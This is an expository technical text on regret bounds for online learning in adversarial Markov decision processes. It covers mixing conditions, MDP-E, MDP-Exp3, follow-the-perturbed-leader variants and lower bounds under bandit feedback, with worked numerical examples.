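*Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* gives an example of a process with one recurrent class but no finite mixing time. The process has two states and switches between them at every step, whatever the learner does. It spends half of its time in each state, but a copy that starts in state 1 is never in the same state as a copy that starts in state 2. The process never mixes because the L1 distance between the two copies' distributions is always 2.

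Long-run averages can be misleading in such a process. Suppose the process alternates between two states whatever the learner does. State 1 costs 1 on even steps and 0 on odd steps, and state 2 does the reverse. The long-run calculation gives an average cost of 1/2, but the learner incurs a cost of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, depending on where it started. Its true regret is zero, because every policy follows the same path from the same start. Measured against the long-run average, its regret would be T/2 or −T/2.

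Some non-periodic processes also violate the condition. Neu and colleagues show that it holds exactly when, under every policy, any two states share a possible next state. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to itself or to state 1 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 share no next state, so the difference between two distributions may not shrink in a single step, but it does shrink over several steps, and the effect of the starting state fades. Neu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm still works in such cases, with larger regret.

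Even the unichain condition excludes many ordinary problems. In *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) observe that when transitions are deterministic, two states in which the learner can choose to stay are enough to violate it. The courier's two towns violate it for this reason, and paging violates it too. The condition is also hard to check. Even-Dar and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They suggest that if some policies mix very slowly, the learner could aim to compete only with those that mix within a chosen time.

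### Moves that cannot be undone

In the experts problem, a bad choice adds at most 1 to the regret because all actions are available again in the next round, but in an MDP a single action can permanently remove the good options.

Suppose the learner's first action takes it to a state on the left or a state on the right, where it then stays for good. Before play begins, the opponent secretly chooses one side to cost 1 per step and the other to cost 0. Any learner goes to one of the two sides with probability at least 1/2, and if that side is the costly one, the learner's expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2. The argument is the same as for the opponent that remembers the learner's first action for ever, but here the opponent needs no memory because the states preserve the effect of that action.

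Knowing the transition law perfectly and seeing all the costs after its first action would not help the learner, because by then it can no longer change sides. Hazan and Al (2016), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, use an example of this kind to show that average regret can vanish only if the learner can return to the states it has left.

Restarts also solve the problem. If the learner returns to the starting state every 100 steps, a wrong first action adds at most 99 to that episode's cost, and the choice between left and right becomes an experts problem with two actions. Over 10,000 episodes, exponential weights has regret of at most about 23,000. Without restarts, the regret over the same million steps could be about 500,000.

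When the process never restarts, researchers commonly assume that the MDP is "communicating", meaning that for any two states some policy leads from the first to the second. Arora and colleagues contrast this with the unichain condition, which restricts what happens under every policy. They also allow states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy, because no learner can be trapped in them.

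Even when the learner can reach every state, changing policy can add to its cost, because it also has to arrive at the right time. Suppose the learner in the two-state example with alternating costs can choose between staying and swapping. The policy "always swap" then costs 0 at every step if it is in phase with the costs, and 1 at every step if it is not. A learner that is out of phase has to stay put for one step before it swaps again. Chandrasekaran and Tewari call this "catching" a policy, which means reaching the state the learner would now be in if it had followed the policy from the beginning.

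### What the learner sees depends on where it goes

In the bandit problem, the probability of seeing an action's cost is the probability $p_t(a)$ that the learner chose itself, so importance weighting is easy. In an MDP, the learner sees the cost of the pair $(s,a)$ only if it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, which happens with probability

$$d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s).$$

The learner sets the second factor directly. The first depends on all of its earlier policies and on the transition law.

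Suppose the workshop owner always runs a good machine and repairs a worn one with probability $q$. The long-run share of days on which the machine is worn is then $0.1/(0.1+0.4q)$. If $q = 1$, the owner sees the cost of repairing a worn machine on a fifth of days. If $q = 1/2$, the machine is worn on a third of days, and the owner sees that cost on a sixth of days. Halving $q$ reduces the number of observations by only a sixth, because the machine is worn more often.

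An owner with the wrong transition law would divide the observed costs by the wrong probability. Suppose $q = 1/2$ and the owner believes that a repair succeeds with probability 0.2, when the true probability is 0.4. The owner then calculates that the machine is worn on half of all days and divides each observed repair cost by 1/4 instead of 1/6. On average, the estimate is two thirds of the true cost. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because the owner would keep dividing by 1/4.

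Some states are also hard to observe. With one state and 5 actions, a learner that chooses uniformly at random sees each action's cost a fifth of the time. But suppose an episode has 10 steps, and at each of the first nine only one of the 5 actions leads towards a particular final state. Random choices then reach that state about once in two million episodes. A learner that knows the transition law can go there deliberately, but otherwise it must first discover the route.

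In an unbroken run, the learner also has to decide which information to use when it calculates $d_t(s)$. If it uses the previous state and action, the current state may turn out to have been nearly certain and all the others to have had a probability close to zero, which would make the estimates very unstable. Neu and colleagues instead start from the state and action $N$ steps earlier and multiply by the transition matrices of the policies used since then. They set $N$ to about $\tau \ln T$, so that the earlier state has little effect on the distribution of the current one. For a mixing time $\tau$ of 10 and a million steps, $N$ is about 140.

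This works only if, under every policy, the long-run fraction of time spent in each state is at least some fixed $\beta > 0$. Full-information feedback does not require this assumption. The workshop does not satisfy it, because an owner who never repairs the machine will eventually stop seeing it in good condition.

### Assumptions and techniques that overcome each obstacle

| Obstacle | What overcomes it |
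|---|---|
| $A^S$ policies | One expert algorithm in each state, guided by the Q-function, or optimisation over the probabilities of visiting each state-action pair |
| Delayed effects | A short mixing time together with slowly changing policies, or restarts |
| Moves that cannot be undone | Restarts, or the assumption that the learner can get from any state to any other |
| Visit probabilities that depend on the transition law | Importance weighting with calculated visit probabilities if the learner knows the law, and confidence sets (ranges of plausible laws) if it does not |

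With known transitions and full information, these techniques bring the dependence on T back to $\sqrt{T}$. Zhao and colleagues list the best known regret, up to logarithms, as $\sqrt{\tau T}$ for an unbroken run with mixing time $\tau$ and $H\sqrt{K}$ for K episodes of length H. Since T = KH in the episodic case, the second rate equals $\sqrt{HT}$, so H plays the same role as $\tau$.

If the learner can get from any state to any other but the process need not mix, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is still possible with full information. Chandrasekaran and Tewari prove this for deterministic transitions, and for random ones if there is at least one state in which the learner can wait. Bandit feedback raises the best possible rate to $T^{2/3}$ in this setting, even with deterministic transitions, because each change of policy adds to the regret.

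## How can one expert algorithm in each state be enough?

A stationary policy consists of one choice for each state, so a learner could run a separate expert algorithm in every state to choose the action there. With 5 actions and 20 states, it would store 100 weights instead of $5^{20}$. But the eventual cost of an action depends on what the learner does later in other states. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2004) showed in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* that the separate algorithms work if each one receives the Q-function of the learner's current policy instead of the immediate costs.

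Their example is a driver on a long road trip. The roads stay the same, but traffic changes all the time, and the radio reports it for every road. So the driver knows the transition law and has full information about the costs. As before, the process never restarts and has mixing time $\tau$.

### The algorithm

The 2009 version of the paper calls the method MDP-E. It can use any expert algorithm whose probabilities change slowly. With exponential weights and a learning rate $\eta$, the learner sets $w_1(s,a)=1$ for every state-action pair and then, at each step $t$ from 1 to T:

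1. sets $\pi_t(a\mid s) = w_t(s,a)/\sum_b w_t(s,b)$ in every state $s$;
2. observes its state $s_t$, draws $a_t$ from $\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)$ and pays $c_t(s_t,a_t)$;
3. sees the whole cost function $c_t$ and computes $Q_t$, the Q-function of $\pi_t$ under $c_t$;
4. sets $w_{t+1}(s,a) = w_t(s,a)\,e^{-\eta Q_t(s,a)}$ for every state and action.

The factor $e^{-\eta}$ has the same role as $1-\varepsilon$ in the earlier version of exponential weights. For step 3 the learner solves a system of linear equations,

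$$Q_t(s,a) = c_t(s,a) - \rho_t^{\pi_t} + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_t(s'), \qquad V_t(s)=\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)Q_t(s,a),$$

where $\rho_t^{\pi}$ is the long-run average cost of policy $\pi$ under $c_t$. The learner updates the weights in all states, including those it did not visit.

The workshop shows how the separate algorithms affect each other. Suppose the cost table is the same every day, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the owner starts with equal weights, so the chance of a repair is 1/2 in both states. When the machine is good, repairing it costs 1 more than running it and leads to the same chances for tomorrow. The Q-value of repairing is therefore always 1 higher, and the weight on repairing falls steadily. When the machine is worn, the comparison depends on how often the owner repairs a good machine, because an owner who often does so gains little from having one. Solving the equations shows that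 repairing a worn machine has the lower Q-value only if the owner repairs a good one with probability below 0.375, which first happens on the seventh day. The weights in the worn state therefore move towards running for six days and then towards repairing, which is the better action in the long run.

Each expert algorithm faces costs that depend on the choices of the others. The guarantee for exponential weights still applies, because it holds for every sequence of costs. With full information, the learner's policies depend only on past cost functions and not on its random path, so an oblivious opponent's choices determine all the Q-functions in advance.

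### The performance-difference lemma

The proof that MDP-E works begins in the idealised setting, in which the learner pays the long-run average cost of its current policy at every step. Even-Dar and colleagues compare the learner's policy $\pi_t$ with any fixed policy $\pi$ through an identity now known as the performance-difference lemma:

$$\rho_t^{\pi_t} - \rho_t^{\pi} = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \big(\pi_t(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_t(s,a).$$

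Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$.

To prove it, average both sides of the equation for $Q_t(s,a)$ over the state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits in the long run, which means weighting each pair by $d^\pi(s)\pi(a\mid s)$. The costs average to $\rho_t^\pi$. The next state again has distribution $d^\pi$, because following $\pi$ leaves that distribution unchanged. The result is

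$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\pi(a\mid s)Q_t(s,a) = \rho_t^\pi - \rho_t^{\pi_t} + \sum_s d^\pi(s)V_t(s).$$

Replacing $V_t(s)$ with $\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)Q_t(s,a)$ and rearranging gives the lemma.

The owner who never repairs the machine pays 0.5 a day, while the comparison policy, which repairs only a worn machine, costs 0.2 a day. Under the owner's policy, the Q-value of running a worn machine is 0. Repairing it costs 0.5 more than the daily average, but with probability 0.4 it leads to a good machine. A good machine runs for ten days on average and saves 0.5 a day, so the Q-value of repairing is 0.5 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.5. Under the comparison policy the machine is worn on a fifth of days, so the lemma correctly gives a difference of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 a day. Comparing immediate costs at the states the owner visited had suggested no regret.

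Adding up the lemma over all steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\rho_t^{\pi_t}-\rho_t^\pi\big) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\left[\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_a\big(\pi_t(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)Q_t(s,a)\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the regret of the expert algorithm in state $s$, with the Q-values as its costs. The sum over time can move inside the sum over states because the comparison policy and the transition law are fixed, so $d^\pi(s)$ is the same at every step. If every expert algorithm has regret at most B, then the whole sum is at most B, regardless of the number of states, because the weights $d^\pi(s)$ add up to 1.

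The lemma also holds with the two policies exchanged, but that form does not help here. Its weights would be the visit frequencies of the learner's own policy, which change at every step, and its Q-function would be that of the best fixed policy, which the learner does not know.

### Slowly changing policies

Outside the idealised setting, the learner can incur an extra cost at each step of up to $\|d_t-d^{\pi_t}\|_1$, the distance between its actual distribution over states and the long-run distribution of its current policy. The second half of the proof shows that this distance is small if the policy changes slowly.

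Suppose that from one step to the next the action probabilities in any state change by at most $\delta$ in total. Two policies that differ by $\delta$ in every state also produce next-state distributions that differ by at most $\delta$, if they start from the same distribution. The policy that the learner used $j$ steps ago differs from the current one by at most $j\delta$, so using it instead of the current policy shifted the next distribution by at most that much. The process has since taken $j-1$ more steps, each of which shrinks the shift by a factor of at least $e^{-1/\tau}$. Summing over all earlier steps and adding the effect of the starting state gives

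$$\|d_t-d^{\pi_t}\|_1 \le 2e^{-(t-1)/\tau} + \delta\sum_{j\ge1} j\,e^{-(j-1)/\tau} \le 2e^{-(t-1)/\tau} + (\tau+1)^2\delta.$$

The mixing time is squared because a longer mixing time has two effects. The state distribution depends on more of the old policies, and the oldest of these differ more from the current policy.

For exponential weights, $\delta$ is at most $\eta$ times the largest absolute Q-value, so a small learning rate keeps the policy nearly constant.

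### The regret bound

Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the expert algorithm's probabilities change by at most $\sqrt{\log A/t}$ at step $t$. Summing the distances over all steps then adds at most $4\tau^2\sqrt{T\log A}+2\tau$ to the regret, and the comparison policy's own start adds another $2\tau$. Dividing the total by T, they obtain

$$\text{average regret} \le 4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\log A}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{3\tau\log A}{T}} + \frac{4\tau}{T}.$$

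With 4 actions, a mixing time of 5 and a million steps, the first term is about 0.118, the second 0.005 and the third 0.00002. The bound on average regret is therefore about 0.12 per step, or 12% of the largest possible cost. Nearly all of it comes from the slow-change argument rather than the expert algorithms.

The second term is too small, because the 2009 paper assumes an expert algorithm with regret $\sqrt{TM\log A}$ when costs lie between 0 and M. Multiplying all costs by M multiplies the regret by M, so the bound should grow with M rather than $\sqrt{M}$. The Q-values have a range proportional to $\tau$, so the second term should be of order $\tau\sqrt{\log A/T}$. The 2004 version used the standard expert bound, which gives $3\tau\sqrt{\log A/T}$, or 0.018 in the example. The first term grows with $\tau^2$ and remains the largest, so the correction hardly changes the total.

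Neu and colleagues found two further problems. The original proof treats Q-values as lying between 0 and $3\tau$, but they can be negative, as the value of −1.5 in the workshop shows. This is easy to repair because exponential weights gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every action's cost, so only the width of the range matters. They show that every Q-value lies between $-(2\tau+3)$ and $2\tau+3$. The second problem is that larger Q-values also make the policy change faster. The slow-change assumption can still hold, up to a constant, if the learning rate is proportional to $1/\tau$.

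Their own proof keeps the learning rate explicit. Apart from a start-up cost of at most $4(\tau+1)$, the regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \frac{(2\tau+3)^2}{2}\,\eta T + (2\tau+3)(\tau+1)^2\,\eta T.$$

The first two terms are the regret of the expert algorithms, and the third comes from the lag in the state distribution. For large $\tau$ the third term grows like $\tau^3$ and the second like $\tau^2$, so the learner should adapt more slowly than an expert algorithm on its own would. With the best $\eta$, which is of order $\tau^{-3/2}\sqrt{\ln A/T}$, the leading term of the regret is $2\tau^{3/2}\sqrt{2T\ln A}$.

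In the example, $\eta$ is about 0.00005, and the action probabilities in any state change by at most 0.00065 in total per step. The table compares the average regret that each version of the proof guarantees in this example, leaving out start-up costs.

| Version | Lag in the state distribution | Expert algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 paper | 0.235 | 0.018 | 0.253 |
| 2009 paper | 0.118 | 0.005 | 0.122 |
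| 2009 paper with the standard expert bound | 0.118 | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| Neu and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.055 |

The 2004 figure for the lag is twice the 2009 figure because the earlier proof also counted a lag for the comparison policy, which never changes.

*Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) further reduces the dependence on the mixing time, from $\tau^{3/2}$ to $\sqrt{\tau}$. It proves regret of order $\sqrt{\tau T(\ln S+\ln A)}\,\ln T$ with a different method, which optimises the long-run visit frequencies of all state-action pairs together. The bound also gains a $\ln S$ term, which is about 14 for a million states, and an extra factor of $\ln T$.

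### Following the perturbed leader

MDP-E must solve a system of S linear equations at every step. *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, 2009) reduces this computation with an algorithm called Lazy FPL, where FPL stands for "follow the perturbed leader". It uses the same idea as the perturbed-leader method for the idealised setting, but keeps each policy for a while so that the process has time to settle.

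The learner divides the run into phases, with phase $m$ lasting about $m^{1/3-\epsilon}$ steps for a small $\epsilon>0$. At the start of each phase, it averages all the cost functions seen so far and solves one linear program to find the best policy for that average. At each step of the phase, it adds a small random number to the estimated long-run cost of each action and takes the action with the smallest sum. The random numbers lie between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps up to the end of the phase. They are independent and follow the same distribution throughout a phase, so the learner in effect follows one randomised policy until the next phase begins.

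With $\epsilon$ close to zero, a million steps contain about 39,000 phases, and the final phase is about 34 steps long. The learner therefore solves about 39,000 linear programs, while MDP-E evaluates a policy a million times. As the phases grow longer, the average computation per step falls towards zero.

The guarantee is weaker, with expected regret of order $T^{3/4+\epsilon}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. This is roughly because there are about $T^{3/4}$ phases, and each adds some regret while the algorithm settles into a new policy. The bound also contains the factor $(S+3)A^2$. With 10 states, 4 actions and a mixing time of 5, it exceeds the largest possible total cost until $T$ is more than $10^{20}$, so it guarantees nothing at practical run lengths. The algorithm may still do much better than its bound.

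The paper is mainly about long-run behaviour. The average regret of Lazy FPL along the learner's actual path vanishes with probability 1, whereas the bounds for MDP-E concern the expected total cost. A variant called Q-FPL replaces the linear program with small updates in the style of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that does not need the transition law. Its average regret also vanishes with probability 1, but no rate is given.

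### Bandit feedback

Even-Dar and colleagues left bandit feedback as an open problem. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin adapted Lazy FPL to it by choosing actions at random in some phases, and showed that the average regret vanishes, again without a rate. Neu and colleagues proved the first rate in 2010, with regret of order $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$ for a learner that knows the transition law.

Their algorithm, MDP-Exp3, keeps an expert algorithm in every state and replaces the unseen cost function with an estimate:

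$$\hat c_t(s,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{c_t(s,a)}{\mu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)} & \text{if } (s,a)=(s_t,a_t),\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_t(s)$ is the visit probability described earlier, which the learner calculates from its path up to N steps before. The learner then computes a Q-function from $\hat c_t$ exactly as MDP-E does from $c_t$. The Q-function's equations are linear in the costs, so if the estimated costs are right on average, the estimated Q-values are too. The learner also takes a uniformly random action with a small probability $\gamma$, which keeps $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ from falling too close to zero.

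For example, the workshop owner who always runs a good machine and repairs a worn one with probability 1/2 sees the cost of a repair on one day in six, and records it as 6 instead of 1. With that estimate and zeros everywhere else, the Q-value of repairing a worn machine is 2 higher than that of running it. Since the owner records the estimate on a sixth of days, it adds 1/3 to the difference on average, which is what the true repair cost contributes.

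The learner must also wait N steps before letting each estimate affect its policy. The calculation of $\mu_t$ is correct only if the path up to step $t-N$ determines the policies used since then. If the learner chose those policies using more recent observations, they would depend on the states whose probabilities it is calculating. Because of the delay, the learner must store N policies, which takes 14,000 numbers when N = 140 and there are 20 states and 5 actions.

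In the journal version (2014), Neu and colleagues analysed almost the same algorithm more carefully and proved regret of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^3\,T A\ln A\,\ln T}{\beta}},$$

plus a term of order $\tau^2\ln T$. The number $\beta$ is the smallest long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state. The improvement comes from a better estimate of how fast the policy changes. An estimated Q-value can be as large as order $1/\gamma$, and the 2010 proof assumed that the policy could change by up to $\eta/\gamma$ at each step. Ignoring all other factors, the regret was then at most about

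$$\frac1\eta+\gamma T+\frac{\eta T}{\gamma},$$

which is smallest, at order $T^{2/3}$, when $\eta=T^{-2/3}$ and $\gamma=T^{-1/3}$. The journal proof uses the fact that exponential weights changes the probability of an action in proportion to that probability. Very large estimates arise only for actions with very small probabilities, so the product $\pi_t(a\mid s)\,|\hat Q_t(s,a)|$ is at most $4(\tau+2)/\beta$, whatever $\gamma$ is. The last term then becomes $\eta T$. With $\gamma$ proportional to $\eta$, and $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, all three terms are of order $\sqrt T$.

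Over a billion steps, $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$ is about 2.7 million and $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ is about 144,000, before the other factors. With them included, for 4 actions, a mixing time of 5 and $\beta=0.05$, the main term of the 2010 bound falls below the largest possible total cost only after more than 100 million steps. The journal version does not give the value of its constant, so its bound can't be checked this way. As in the one-state bandit problem, only the logarithm of T is open to improvement.

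Both proofs use the condition $\beta>0$ to show by induction that $\mu_t(s)$ stays away from zero. If the policies have changed slowly so far, the state distribution is close to the long-run distribution of the current policy, and every $\mu_t(s)$ is at least $\beta/2$. The estimates are then small enough that the next policy also changes slowly. The first policies meet the slow-change requirement because the algorithm keeps its weights constant for the first 2N − 1 steps.

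The assumption brings the number of states back into the bound. The shares of time in all S states add up to 1, so $\beta$ is at most 1/S, and $\sqrt{1/\beta}$ is at least $\sqrt S$. To set $\eta$ and $\gamma$, the learner must also know a positive lower bound on $\beta$ and an upper bound on $\tau$. Neu and colleagues note that the transition law determines both quantities in principle, but it is unclear how to compute the minimum over all policies efficiently. The assumption also removes the need to explore, because every policy visits every state often enough. Policy optimisation, the corresponding method for episodic problems, must often deliberately seek out rarely visited states.

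## What if the process does not soon forget its past?

MDP-E and MDP-Exp3 need a short mixing time, but in many ordinary processes the effect of the starting state never fades. For these, researchers replace mixing with the weaker condition that the process is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.

### Cycles that never merge

The diameter D of a communicating process is the largest expected number of steps between two states when the learner takes the fastest route:

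$$D = \max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

If the transitions are deterministic, the process is like a map of one-way roads between states. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a state, so within S steps it returns to a state it has already visited and then repeats the same cycle for ever.

Suppose a delivery van drives along one road a day between three towns. Roads lead from town 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 1, and from 2 back to 1, so the diameter is 2. If two vans circle through all three towns, one starting in town 1 and the other in town 2, they stay one town apart for ever, so the process never mixes.

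In such a process, unlike in the episodic problem, adding up the cost functions does not reveal the best policy. Suppose parking costs 1 a day, but is free in town 1 on days 1, 4, 7, in town 2 on days 2, 5, 8, in town 3 on days 3, 6, 9, and so on. A van that starts in town 1 on day 1 and moves to the next town each day never pays, while one that follows the same route a day behind pays every day. Yet each town is free every third day, so the summed costs are the same for all three.

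A learner that changes its cycle must also reach the position it would have had if it had followed the new cycle from the start, which can take several steps. Suppose the van has gone back and forth between towns 1 and 2 since day 1, and on day 4, in town 2, the learner decides to circle instead. A van that had circled from the start would now be in town 1. The learner cannot match that van's position on day 5 or day 6, but it can on day 7 by going to town 1, back to town 2, and then to town 1 again.

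Dekel and Hazan (2013) proved in *Better Rates for Any Adversarial Deterministic MDP* that the learner can always catch up. Let $\gamma$ be the greatest common divisor of the lengths of all cycles. The states fall into $\gamma$ groups, which the process visits in turn. There is a number $d$ such that, for every $\ell \ge d$, a route of exactly $\gamma\ell$ steps joins any two states in the same group. The learner and the benchmark policy begin in the same state, so they are always in the same group. On the van's map $\gamma$ is 1 and $d$ is 5, so the van can join any cycle after exactly five days.

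### Bandit feedback with deterministic transitions

Arora and colleagues gave the first algorithm with a regret rate for this setting, MarcoPolo. It has two levels.

The lower level assumes that the learner knows the length $k$ of the best policy's cycle and a state $\bar s$ where that cycle begins. The learner gets into phase with the cycle and then, every $k$ steps, chooses a route that starts and ends in $\bar s$. It represents each route as a vector with $SAk$ entries, one for each combination of state, action and position in the cycle. An entry is 1 if the route uses that combination and 0 otherwise, so a route's cost is the sum of the costs of the combinations it uses. The problem is then bandit linear optimisation, in which a learner picks a vector and sees only a total cost that is linear in it. An existing algorithm for this problem gives regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

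In fact the learner does not know $k$ and $\bar s$, but there are at most $S^2$ possible pairs. The upper level divides the run into blocks of $b$ steps, uses Exp3 to choose a pair for each block, and restarts the lower level each time. The lower level's regret is of order $\sqrt b$ per block, or $T/\sqrt b$ in total. Exp3 makes $T/b$ choices with costs of up to $b$ each, so its regret is of order $b\sqrt{T/b} = \sqrt{bT}$. With $b=\sqrt T$, both terms are of order $T^{3/4}$.

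The constants in the bound are so large that, with three states, two actions and cycles of up to three steps, its main term falls below $T$ only after about $10^{14}$ steps. Arora and colleagues also assume that, for some fixed number $d$, every state can be reached from every other in exactly $d$ steps, which rules out many periodic maps. Dekel and Hazan removed this restriction and reduced the regret from order $T^{3/4}$ to order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

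### Why bandit feedback cannot do better

The rate $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible up to logarithms. The proof comes from the bandit problem with switching costs, where each change of action adds a fee of 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a lower bound for this problem, but allowed the costs to drift. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that regret must be at least of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$ even if all costs lie between 0 and 1.

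To turn this problem into an MDP, let the state be the previous action. There are then A states, action $j$ always leads to state $j$, and the cost is

$$c'_t(i,j) = \tfrac12\big(c_t(j) + \mathbf 1[i\neq j]\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1[i\neq j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ differ and 0 otherwise. The factor 1/2 keeps costs between 0 and 1. The policy "always choose $j$" pays the fee at most once, so the best policy in the MDP is at least as good as the best fixed action, apart from that fee. Any learner with low regret in this MDP would therefore also have low regret with switching costs. The MDP is communicating, since the learner can reach any state in one step. It does not mix, because the policy of always repeating the previous action keeps each state's occupant there for ever, and so the result does not contradict the $\sqrt T$ bound for MDP-Exp3.

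The opponent in the proof hides a small difference between actions behind a random level that they share. It secretly picks one action $j^*$ and sets

$$c_t(j) = \tfrac12 + W_t - \varepsilon\,\mathbf 1[j=j^*],$$

cutting off any values outside the range from 0 to 1. The learner sees one number per step and cannot tell whether a low cost comes from a low $W_t$ or from the advantage $\varepsilon$. It can find out only by comparing the costs of different actions at steps with similar levels, and for that it has to switch.

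This works only with the right kind of random level. If the levels at different steps were independent, the learner could play each action many times in a row and average its costs, with only A − 1 switches. If the level were an ordinary random walk, which adds a random number at every step, neighbouring levels would be similar, but over T steps the walk would drift far outside the range.

Dekel and colleagues used a process in between, a "multi-scale random walk". The level at each step is the level at an earlier "parent" step plus an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. Changing the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to 0 gives the parent of step $t$. The parent of step 7 is step 6, whose parent is step 4, whose parent is the start. Each level is the sum of at most about $\log_2 T$ random numbers, so the walk stays in range. For any one switch, at most about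 $\log_2 T$ steps come after it while their parents come before it, so the switch allows only that many useful comparisons.

With two actions and a million steps, the proof sets $\varepsilon$ to about 0.00007 and $\sigma$ to about 0.0056. The noise in one comparison is about 80 times the better action's advantage, so the learner needs about 6,300 comparisons to detect it. Each switch gives it at most 20 comparisons, so it needs more than 300 switches. The fees for these switches would total more than 300, while knowing the better action would save at most 70 over the whole run. The explicit lower bound for these numbers is only about 6, but it grows faster than $\sqrt T$.

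The same argument gives a trade-off between regret and switching. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order $T^\alpha$ without switching costs, an opponent can force it to switch $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times, up to logarithmic factors. Exp3 has $\alpha = 1/2$, so it may switch in a constant fraction of steps, again up to logarithmic factors.

### Full information: switch rarely and catch up

With full information, the learner can follow one cycle and still see what all the others would have cost. Chandrasekaran and Tewari used this to bring the regret back to order $\sqrt T$. For deterministic transitions, they treat each cycle, together with its starting state, as an expert and use a version of follow the perturbed leader that rarely switches experts.

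The random numbers in their version follow an exponential distribution with parameter $\lambda$, which is "memoryless", meaning that if a number exceeds $w$, the chance that it also exceeds $w+x$ is $e^{-\lambda x}$. A cycle is the leader because its random advantage exceeds some threshold. One more step raises the threshold by at most 1, so each random number that matters adds at most about $\lambda$ to the chance that the cycle loses its lead. At most $S+1$ numbers matter, so the expected number of switches is at most $(S+1)\lambda T$. The random numbers also distort the totals by about $S\log(SA)/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, both terms are of order $\sqrt T$.

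After each switch the learner takes $\gamma d$ steps to reach the state where the new cycle would have been, incurring a cost of at most $\gamma d$. Since $d$ is of order at most $S^2$, the total regret is of order $S^3\gamma\sqrt{T\log(SA)}$. The learner can find the leading cycle efficiently by solving one linear program for each starting state and cycle length.

Random transitions make catching up harder, because the learner cannot be sure of reaching a particular state at a particular time. Chandrasekaran and Tewari assume that there is a state $s^*$ where the learner can wait. From $s^*$, the learner can reach any target within 2D steps with probability at least 1/2, because the expected time is at most D. At least one of those 2D arrival times must then have probability at least 1/(4D). By waiting in $s^*$ before it leaves, the learner can make this time the same number $\ell$ for every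 target. To switch to a new policy, it then does the following:

1. It goes to $s^*$.
2. It draws a target from the distribution of states that the new policy would have had $\ell$ steps from now, if the learner had followed it from the beginning.
3. It tries to be in the target state exactly $\ell$ steps later.
4. If it succeeds, it starts the new policy with probability $p^*/p$, where $p$ is the chance of success for this target and $p^*$ is the smallest such chance for any target. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

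The random choice in step 4 gives every target the same overall chance $p^*$ of ending the procedure, so the learner's state has exactly the distribution it would have had under the new policy. Without this choice, the learner would end up too often in states that are easy to reach. The proof bounds the expected duration by $48D^2$ steps, but a direct count gives $12D^2$, since the learner needs at most $4D$ attempts on average and each takes at most about $3D$ steps.

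The resulting regret is of order $D^2\sqrt{TS\log A}$, but the algorithm keeps a separate random number for every deterministic policy, so it is practical only for very small problems. A faster algorithm is hard to find because, as in the parking example, summed costs do not reveal the best policy. Chandrasekaran and Tewari know of no efficient way to find the best fixed policy in a general communicating process, even when all the costs are available.

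They summarise how the best regret depends on T in this way:

| | No states | Every policy mixes | Communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Bandit feedback | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

The $\sqrt T$ for bandit feedback with mixing also requires every policy to visit every state often enough.

### Bandit feedback with random transitions

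The bandit results above cover deterministic transitions. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback* (Dai, Luo and Chen, 2022) extends them to random transitions, again for a learner that knows the transition law and has a state where it can wait. The learner divides the run into J blocks, begins each with the catch-up procedure, and follows one policy for the rest of the block.

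Catching up adds about $JD^2$ to the regret in total. Running exponential weights over all policies, with one choice per block, adds about $TS\sqrt{A/J}$. The best J balances these two terms and gives regret of order $A^{1/3}(SDT)^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 10 and a billion steps, the learner uses about 585,000 blocks of roughly 1,700 steps, and the bound is about 6% of the largest possible total cost.

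This algorithm matches the lower bound's dependence on T, but it keeps a weight for each of the $A^S$ policies. Dai and colleagues also give a version that adds random numbers to the cost of each state-action pair at each step. It can then find its next policy with one call to an "oracle", a subroutine that returns the best fixed policy for any sequence of costs. Its regret is of order $A^{1/2}(SD)^{2/3}T^{5/6}$. In the example, this bound falls below the largest possible total cost only after about 200 billion steps. This version is efficient only if the oracle is, and researchers have found no polynomial-time oracle.

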